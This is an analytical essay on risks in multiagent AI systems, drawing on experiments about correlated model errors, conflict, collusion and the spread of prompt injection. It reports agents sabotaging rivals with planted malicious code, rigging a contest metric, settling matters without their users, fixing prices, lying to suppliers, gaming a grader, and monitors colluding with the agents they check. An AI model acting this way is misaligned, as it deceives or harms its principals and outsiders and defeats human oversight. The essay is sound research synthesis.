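Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents that mostly ran on the same model. In an early version of one experiment, many agents came online at the same moment to build a computer game together, and 18 of 30 created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another exercise, Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, and more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

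When agents choose the same name, the clash wastes only a few minutes. But people working separately would rarely choose the same one, because the number of possible names is practically endless. If agents can make the same arbitrary choice, they can presumably make the same bad choice.

The result was worse in the second experiment, where agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only so many at once and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The tactic might have worked if only one agent had used it, but all of them did, and they flooded the system.

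This example probably involves both mechanisms. The agents chose the same tactic because they were so similar, and the congestion then gave each one more reason to keep asking. Network engineers long ago dealt with a version of this problem by making each device wait a random time before retrying. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but adds that this would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

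In the third experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an open-world fantasy game in a shared code repository. With 80 agents, swarms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but few became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent worked in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 swarms both shared files and got their changes accepted. All the games were bad. Assigning roles in advance, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

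The agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had in effect avoided the problem. An agent that never touches other agents' files can't easily break them, but it can't correct them either. Keeping to separate files also won't work for tasks that can't be divided.

The fourth experiment used a "hidden profile", a design from research on human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the right one. An agent that had all the facts and decided alone was correct nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were correct in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%.

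The groups could do worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss because the shared facts were misleading and discussion did not change the first impression. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same way when members don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once the others agree. The errors had a common cause in the evidence as well as the model, so four agents running on four different models would still have started from the same misleading facts.

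Anthropic cautions that deployed agents will vary more than these did, because they will have different histories, and therefore different material in their contexts, and presumably won't all be Claudes. Thirty agents that start at the same moment with nearly identical prompts are close to the worst case. Anthropic still expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

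### Whether different models restore independence

Mixing models from different companies is an obvious response, but the models' errors are not fully independent. If they were, three models from three companies would give close to the one-in-a-million protection. Several studies have measured how far real models fall short of this.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong answer, using hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues,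 better models will fail less often, but a larger share of their remaining failures will coincide.

A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

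These percentages count only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the "tenth of failures" in the common-cause model, which depends on how often one model fails when another does. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the test rather than in the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at exam questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and found that the test was flawed.

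*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth using the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

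All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The average judge was wrong on about 325 items, so all nine judges shared around 16% of the average judge's errors. On this evidence, it isn't extreme to assume that a tenth of failures are shared. But the items came from a collection known for dividing human readers, and "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so clearer questions might produce less overlap.

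Computer programs are a better test because their output is right or wrong regardless of opinion. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, many models and three programming languages, and ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million inputs each. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was using the wrong circle to check whether three points fit inside a given radius, and it appeared across agent systems and languages.

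Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method, but one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for most of the gain. Without it, the average program failed on about 173 inputs, which makes 131 a much smaller improvement. Voting overruled one program's peculiar error very well but was rather bad at removing the error that many programs shared.

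Backup programs add more reliability when they come from different models, but their errors still overlap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Three programs by the same model gained 27% of the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have given, while three programs from a mixture of models gained 44%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The overlap also grew on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed, and unusual conditions are when a backup is most needed.

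Mixing models also has a drawback, because it usually means adding weaker ones. Nogueira and colleagues found no combination more reliable than the best single model. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and mixed teams of peers gained only 2 points.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure of catastrophic risk. A hospital network might reasonably accept slightly more errors each day in return for a lower chance that every hospital makes the same error. Ron's experiment gives some support for this tradeoff, since the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three failed on 419. Using a mixture of models protects best against a fault that only one of them has.

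Using different models protects much less well against a cause outside the models, such as a task that is hard for all of them. Ron and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which depend on choosing the right circle, and that programs from several agent systems got them wrong. Agents may also share a data source, a cloud provider or a set of instructions. If the redesigned drug label is ambiguous, fifty hospitals running fifty different models could still misread it.

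## Conflict between agents with incompatible tasks

The fifty hospital agents that misread a drug label had compatible tasks. Agents can also do harm when their principals want different things and one agent can finish its task only by undoing another's. Fighting is wasteful, so there is nearly always a deal both sides would prefer. In 1995, James Fearon set out political science's standard explanation of why countries go to war anyway, and much of it applies to software agents too.

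### Why agents fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose two sides want a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a fight and loses 0.1 by fighting, even if it wins, so each can expect 0.4. If they split the prize peacefully, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both better off.

If each side thinks it would win 70% of the time, each expects 0.6 from fighting and won't accept less. Two shares of 0.6 add up to 1.2, so no split satisfies both. In general, a deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the total value lost by fighting. Here the limit is 1.2 and the estimates add up to 1.4.

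The sides could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Suppose A would win either 50% or 80% of fights, and only A knows which. B could offer A 0.7 of the prize, which A would accept in either case, or 0.4, which A would accept only if it is weak. The high offer leaves B with 0.3. The low offer gives B 0.6 if A is weak and, after losses from fighting, an average of 0.1 if A is strong. If B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 0.475 to B on average (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1). B therefore does better with the low offer, even though it leads to a fight whenever A is strong. A can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would announce the same thing.

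Even when neither side has private information, a deal can fail because neither can make a binding promise. Suppose a prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A and B are evenly matched today, but tomorrow A will be able to win 90% of fights. A promises B half the prize. Tomorrow, however, A could expect 0.8 from fighting, so it would have no reason to leave B more than 0.2. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now, so it fights. Agents on a shared computer can be in a similar position, because the first to take over the administrator's account can lock the others out.

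Two agents that would both rather share can also end up fighting if each wrongly expects the other to attack. Suppose attacking first raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Attacking a peaceful rival is then worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from sharing. But an agent that waits while its rival attacks gets 0.35, and one that attacks at the same time gets 0.4. With these numbers, attacking is better for any agent that thinks its rival will probably attack.

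### Three agents, one program and three languages

After seeing similar behaviour in real use, Anthropic built an experiment in which agents had incompatible instructions. In each episode, three agents ran on the same Claude model, each in its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a program's Python backend. One agent had to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed the agents over four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

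Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code, some of it self-replicating, that they disguised as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one agent gave up; truce; and unresolved, where the agents were still fighting when time ran out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

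The 98% figure measures only how the fights ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out by force before later reversing this and agreeing to a truce. If the server had been running a hospital's records, staff would have had no reliable system until then.

Much of the fighting seems to have come from agents wrongly believing that the others were hostile. The agents that made peace had worked out that the others were only following different instructions. They then left apologies in the shared code, removed their malicious programs and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". Telling each agent at the start that two others had conflicting instructions might have prevented much of the conflict, although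 Anthropic doesn't report trying this.

Correct beliefs would have solved only part of the problem, because the agents couldn't split the prize. A program that is one-third Rust, one-third Go and one-third TypeScript would satisfy none of them. Fearon's answer is that the sides can draw lots, which gives each a fair chance of the whole prize without a fight. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents similarly held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers handed the code over to the winner.

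The tournament wasn't entirely fair. In one episode, the Rust agent looked for metrics that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and its private reasoning included a reminder not to be caught "metric shopping". After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents kept to the agreement, although nothing forced them to, and stopped following their users' instructions.

The contest was certainly better than more sabotage, but it left two of the three users without the rewrite they had asked for, and they had never agreed to a contest. They might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain than about speed. The agents should have stopped and asked, as some did. Anthropic describes a trade-off in which agents that can settle more by themselves leave people with less oversight.

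All three agents in each episode ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Claude agent and a GPT agent would also make peace. Agents may find it easier to predict copies of themselves, but similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all of them lose if everyone does. Although the agents could talk to one another, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment.

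### Rivals in a simulated market

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test run by the testing company Andon Labs, agents compete directly for money. Each agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year at the same location as its rivals. The agents can email and trade with one another, and they buy stock from simulated suppliers. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine. Futurism reported in February 2026 that, in an early round, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, misdirected its rivals and overcharged those that badly needed stock.

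Agreements between AI agents can fail when nobody enforces them, as a game from July 2026 shows. The players were Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), all three paid $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 too, Sol demanded that the management fine or disqualify Opus 5. The management sent the same noncommittal reply to every complaint and took no action.

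Sol had a financial incentive to break the price agreement. If three machines charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each earns about 22 cents for every bottle sold on the street. A machine that charges one cent less takes nearly all the customers and earns 64 cents, until the others respond. Price agreements harm customers, so breaking this one benefited them slightly, but the same incentive would threaten a truce. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

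Training can affect how ruthless an agent is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that recent Claude models had shown, such as lying about having paid refunds, but Opus 4.8 was much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 had negotiated. In the single-player version, run at the highest reasoning setting, the average final balance fell from $10,937 for Opus 4.7 to $2,992 for Opus 4.8.

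After Anthropic removed the training, Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours "disappeared" is therefore too strong. When the model turned down an unethical move, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of punishment rather than ethics, so it might behave worse where it expected no punishment.

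The comparison also isn't a controlled test, since the two models differ in more than this training. The reasoning setting probably accounts for some of the lost profit. Opus 4.8 earned $5,787 at a lower setting, and Andon Labs suspects that at the highest setting it reasoned at such length that it kept running out of memory and had to summarise its notes. Still, the result suggests that training agents to resist being cheated, which people will want, may also teach them to cheat others.

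Later models don't show a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive bargaining in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but still lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

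That lie worked because the supplier couldn't check it, which is another example of the private-information problem. If such lies become common, suppliers will stop believing any quote, and honest buyers will find it harder to reach a deal. Lying isn't necessary for success, though. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it in a lie.

### Agents that share a resource

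Agents can also harm one another by using up a resource they all need. In a 2024 experiment called GovSim, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents fish in the same lake. The lake started with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remained at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish recover completely. If each takes 12, the fish run out in the third month. Even the best model of that time kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs.

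The GovSim agents did not serve users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, it compares a single coordinator that serves all the users with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can message one another.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, which was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but had only 100 million. In the second setting, four programmers each wanted a fix accepted before a release deadline, but there were too few machines to test every fix. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so their agents had to move routine patients to other times. The table shows average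 results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In the teams, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but often had not read it before ordering. When the researchers reran failed episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with about 46% when they reran them without the block.

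Little of this was conflict in the ordinary sense. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. Groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they were given a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable work first. At the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on what other callers said and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team to 95.3%, also above the coordinator. These results are encouraging for an office or clinic that can set rules for its agents, but when the agents belong to strangers, there may be nobody who can appoint a leader.

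Some agents did act aggressively in the computing setting. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because some of the cancelled jobs were less valuable. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

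Agents can also waste a shared resource by leaving part of it idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if they spread out their requests. Groups of Gemini agents that all saw the same record completed an average of 5.04. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but was 5.50 when all nine received the same number. About two-thirds of requests went to the same option in both cases, so the different numbers must have helped by dividing the requests better within each group. Giving agents different numbers doesn't reliably help, because Claude Haiku agents all chose the same option whatever number they received.

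### Whether more capable models are more peaceful

The three-language experiment is the best evidence that more capable models handle these conflicts better. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept escalating, while Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce. Anthropic says the older models behaved this way because they didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do, and more capable models should be better at that. In the computing setting, the Opus 5 agents also shared the benefits more evenly among users than the Sonnet 5 agents did.

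Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace is "not strictly better" in its Mythos models, because they often locked the other agents out first. A more capable agent can use force faster and more effectively. Language models have also escalated simulated wars, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. In vending simulations, GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Andon Labs says GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model the company has seen lie to suppliers.

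A model that is peaceful in one setting can also be ruthless in another. In the computing setting, Opus 5 never stopped another user's job, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so several times per episode. In the vending game, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements and Sol broke two. These counts measure different things, but neither model was more peaceful in both settings. The vending agents were told to make as much money as they could, whereas the computing agents had a user's jobs to finish.

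The bargaining example suggests why greater capability could make conflict either more or less likely. Better judgment brings the two sides' estimates closer to the truth, which makes a deal easier to find. But skill also reduces the losses from fighting, and the range of acceptable deals is only as wide as the two sides' combined losses. If each side's loss from fighting is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.49–0.51, and two agents that each put their chances of winning at 52% have no deal that satisfies both.

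The range also leaves out harm to anyone else. When two agents fight over a server that a hospital depends on, the patients may suffer nearly all of the harm, and both agents can still expect to lose little by fighting. Greater skill won't correct this unless the agents also give weight to people who aren't their principals.

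## Collusion between agents that should compete or work apart

Cooperation can help people, as when two agents stop fighting over a hospital's server, but it can also harm them, as when two shops stop competing for customers. Collusion is cooperation between agents that the people it affects, or those who deployed the agents, don't want. Read literally, this definition would include two security agents cooperating against a thief, who doesn't want them to. The people who object must therefore have some basis for objecting, such as competition law or the purpose of the task.

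Subagents that divide up an orchestrator's task also cooperate, but everyone involved wants them to. *Colosseum* (2026), which studies such teams, counts coordination among members as collusion when it serves a goal other than the team's assigned one. Agents on a team can therefore start colluding without changing whom they talk to.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two petrol stations' agents always charge the same price. If both cut it by five cents when wholesale petrol gets five cents cheaper, they are only responding to the same cost. If each keeps its price high because it expects the other to answer any cut, they are cooperating, which economists call tacit collusion even if the agents have never exchanged a message. Price records may not be enough to tell these cases apart, so a better test is to see what an agent does when its rival can't respond. If it then cuts its price, the expected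 response was holding the price up. US competition law mostly prohibits agreements rather than high prices, so tacit collusion is usually legal, but it can cost customers as much as a cartel.

Two reviewers built on the same model might both approve the same flawed program, usually because they share a blind spot. This isn't collusion if neither verdict depended on the other. They would be colluding if one noticed the flaw and approved the program anyway, expecting the other to return the favour. They could even collude without communicating, if a reviewer reasoned that a copy of itself would go along with this unasked.

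Agents that take separate tests and share their answers are colluding, because the examiner wants to know what each can do alone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had used an unsanctioned message board to get around such a separation. Collusion is harder to identify when sharing is allowed. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind agents that worked on 71 maths problems with a shared library. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved. The agents were free to share methods, but nobody wanted them to share this one, so those that knowingly used it were colluding through a legitimate channel.

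### When a price agreement is stable

A cartel has to survive each member's temptation to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it undercut its own price floor by a cent. Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product and together earn a profit of 1 each day at the agreed price, so each gets 1/*n*. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent gets almost the whole 1 today. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. If δ is the weight a seller puts on tomorrow's profit relative to today's, keeping to the agreement is worth

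(1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(*n*(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth 1. The agreement is therefore stable only if 1/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers need a weight (δ) of at least 2/3, and eight need at least 7/8. If the total profit is $900 a day, each of three sellers gets $300. At δ = 2/3, an endless series of $300 a day is worth exactly $900 now, so a seller earns the same by cheating as by colluding.

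Sellers also have to notice when someone cheats. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a version of the condition for two sellers in which price cuts can go unnoticed. If a rival notices only half of all price cuts, the required weight in the example above rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

AI agents can meet the condition easily because they can change prices often. A seller that discounts the future at 10% a year and sets its price once a year puts a weight of 0.91 on the next round, which is enough to sustain collusion among up to 11 sellers. If it sets its price daily, the weight is 0.9997, enough for more than 3,000 sellers. A cartel that large is hard to believe, so impatience is probably not what stops fast agents from colluding. They still have to settle on a price and detect cheating. Agents have advantages here too, since they can read every public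 price within seconds, and copies of one model may pick the same price without discussing it.

Other features make collusion harder. How much an agent values future profit depends on its instructions, and an agent whose only goal is this week's profit has little reason to protect next month's. A known final day also undermines an agreement, because on that day there is no future profit to protect and everyone cheats. That removes the reason to cooperate the day before, and so on back to the first day.

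### What the pricing experiments found

Earlier pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high, but only after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without such training. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and left notes for itself between rounds. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion.

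The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. Both asked the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the second added that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and total profits came close to a monopolist's with the first prompt. A 2026 revision of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

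The agents' notes occasionally mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 0.04, a small effect for a product that cost 1 to supply. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

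The agents also punished price cuts only weakly. With the profitability prompt, when one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average. That would hardly deter a rival that was good at maximising profit. Prices may have stayed high partly because the agents were reluctant to try undercutting, rather than because the threat of punishment was strong.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a similar game. Each paid the same wholesale price and sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on explicit minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

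Anthropic also counts the matching prices as collusion, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Sellers with identical products and costs would charge the same price even if they competed fiercely, but that price would be barely above wholesale. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. The explicit price floors are much better evidence.

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers, using a small DeepSeek model in a market like Fish's. Each unit costs the seller $1, two competing sellers would charge $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about $1.92. The researchers reported prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they used the two-seller price of $1.47 as the competitive level for every group, although the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table instead uses the competitive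 price that their demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price charged | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $1.51 | 15% |

On these figures, collusion weakened only beyond three sellers, and even five sellers charged well above the competitive price. Each agent's instructions set δ at 0.95, which in the simple model is enough to sustain collusion among up to 20 sellers, so impatience probably doesn't explain the decline. Larger groups had more trouble settling on a price. Three sellers took an average of 208 rounds to converge, four took 542, and five never converged within 1,000.

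Differences between agents also weakened collusion. With two sellers, the price increase fell from 22% to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. With GPT-5-mini, however, the increase was 57% for matched agents, and still 36% and 42% for the first two kinds of mismatch. Collusion is therefore less fragile than the paper's title suggests, at least for that model. But the 57% increase took the price to $2.31, which is more than a monopolist would charge, so GPT-5-mini didn't collude expertly.

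### Whether the prompts invite collusion

These experiments may exaggerate the risk, because a prompt that mentions only profit gives an agent little reason to refuse to join a cartel. Some prompts add further pressure, such as one for a vending game that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents, quoted in *Andon Labs*, notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Agents may also behave worse when they know that a market is simulated. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered a price agreement with "plausible deniability".

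Changing a few sentences in a prompt can affect whether pricing agents keep prices above the competitive level. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish's experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt, but in only 29% with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below the competitive level.

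But agents can collude even when their prompts don't suggest it, and Fish's prompts did not. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post about simulated auctions, every model tested used a messaging channel to fix prices, although no prompt suggested it. Companies will also want their agents to make money, and many will adjust the prompts until they do. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automated this process and found that the revised prompts made collusion more stable, even in new markets. A company could therefore create a colluding agent without intending to.

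Adding a warning to the prompt is not a reliable solution. In Garra's experiment, a warning that the market was monitored reduced the average price under the profitability prompt from $1.73 to $1.58. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, without telling them why, reduced it to $1.51. Each result comes from only seven runs.

Direct instructions not to collude have had opposite effects on different models. In Keppo's experiment, such instructions led matched pairs of GPT-5-mini agents to charge about $1.04, barely above cost. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a much smaller DeepSeek model charged $1.67 when told to maximise profit and $1.90 when also told to avoid collusion. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel raised the price to $2.07. The higher prices left customers even worse off, but profits fell, so the agents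 were not colluding more successfully.

Prompts also can't explain why models behave differently in the same game. Across five runs of the vending competition, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In 24 other business simulations, 12 per model, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine and Opus 4.8 in four, although a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

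There is little evidence yet from real markets, because companies have only recently begun to use language models to set prices. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others, in which older pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This finding is evidence that algorithmic collusion is not just a product of artificial prompts, but the laboratory figures are still a poor guide to how often deployed agents will collude.

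### From high prices to catastrophe

Collusion is much more dangerous between agents that people rely on to check one another than between agents that set prices. Overcharging alone doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, since courts can order refunds and regulators can break up a cartel. But when one agent reviews software that another writes, or watches for dangerous commands while another operates equipment, people are safe only as long as the agents don't cooperate against them.

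Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor independently misses 1% of these attempts. One task in 100,000 then goes wrong. If the monitor colludes with the agent, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, the same as with no monitor. People may even be in more danger than without one, because they trust its reports. Colluding agents can let through errors they recognise, as well as those that both miss because of a shared blind spot.

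Checkers may collude even if they have no wish to cause harm. If two coding agents review each other's work and each gets credit for every approved change, both get more credit by approving everything. A member of a price cartel can profit immediately by betraying the others, but a reviewer gains nothing by exposing its partner unless someone rewards it for doing so. Without a reward, staying quiet is always the better choice. If the reward is ten times what the reviewer gains from each round of mutual approval, and exposure ends the arrangement, staying quiet is worthwhile only when the discount factor δ is at least 0.9.

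More checkers can help, because one that refuses to collude may be enough to expose the rest. In the DeepMind group, 24% of the agents refused to cheat and took steps such as raising the alarm, but the cheating still spread. An alarm is therefore of little use unless someone outside the group acts on it in time.

The evidence for this route to catastrophe is indirect. The pricing experiments show that agents will cooperate at the expense of outsiders when their goal rewards it, but a monitor's goal may reward the opposite. Fable 5 fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which suggests that an agent willing to collude over prices won't necessarily engage in every kind of wrongdoing. A catastrophe would require monitors to cooperate over something extremely dangerous, with no person or independent system able to stop them.

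## How malicious instructions and bad behaviour pass from agent to agent

Bad behaviour can also spread without agents agreeing to it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that Google DeepMind's maths agents found fraudulent proofs while searching their shared library for good techniques. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so the agent that first fooled the grader did not have to propose cheating to the others.

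At least three things can spread from agent to agent: planted instructions, false information and habits. A planted instruction is text meant to make an agent do something its principal wouldn't want, such as sending out private data and forwarding the same text. Hiding such instructions in messages, web pages, files or other material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. An agent may obey them because its model receives both the principal's instructions and everything else the agent reads as text, and doesn't always tell them apart.

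False information spreads through reports and posts. An agent may accept a false claim because it has no way to check it, or because several other agents seem to confirm it. A habit such as cheating spreads when agents see records of other agents doing it. An agent that reads such a record learns a method that works and may infer that it is allowed. A filter that looked for suspicious commands would not flag a rumour or a fraudulent proof.

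### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is

*R* = contacts per hour × chance of passing it on at each contact × hours until clean-up.

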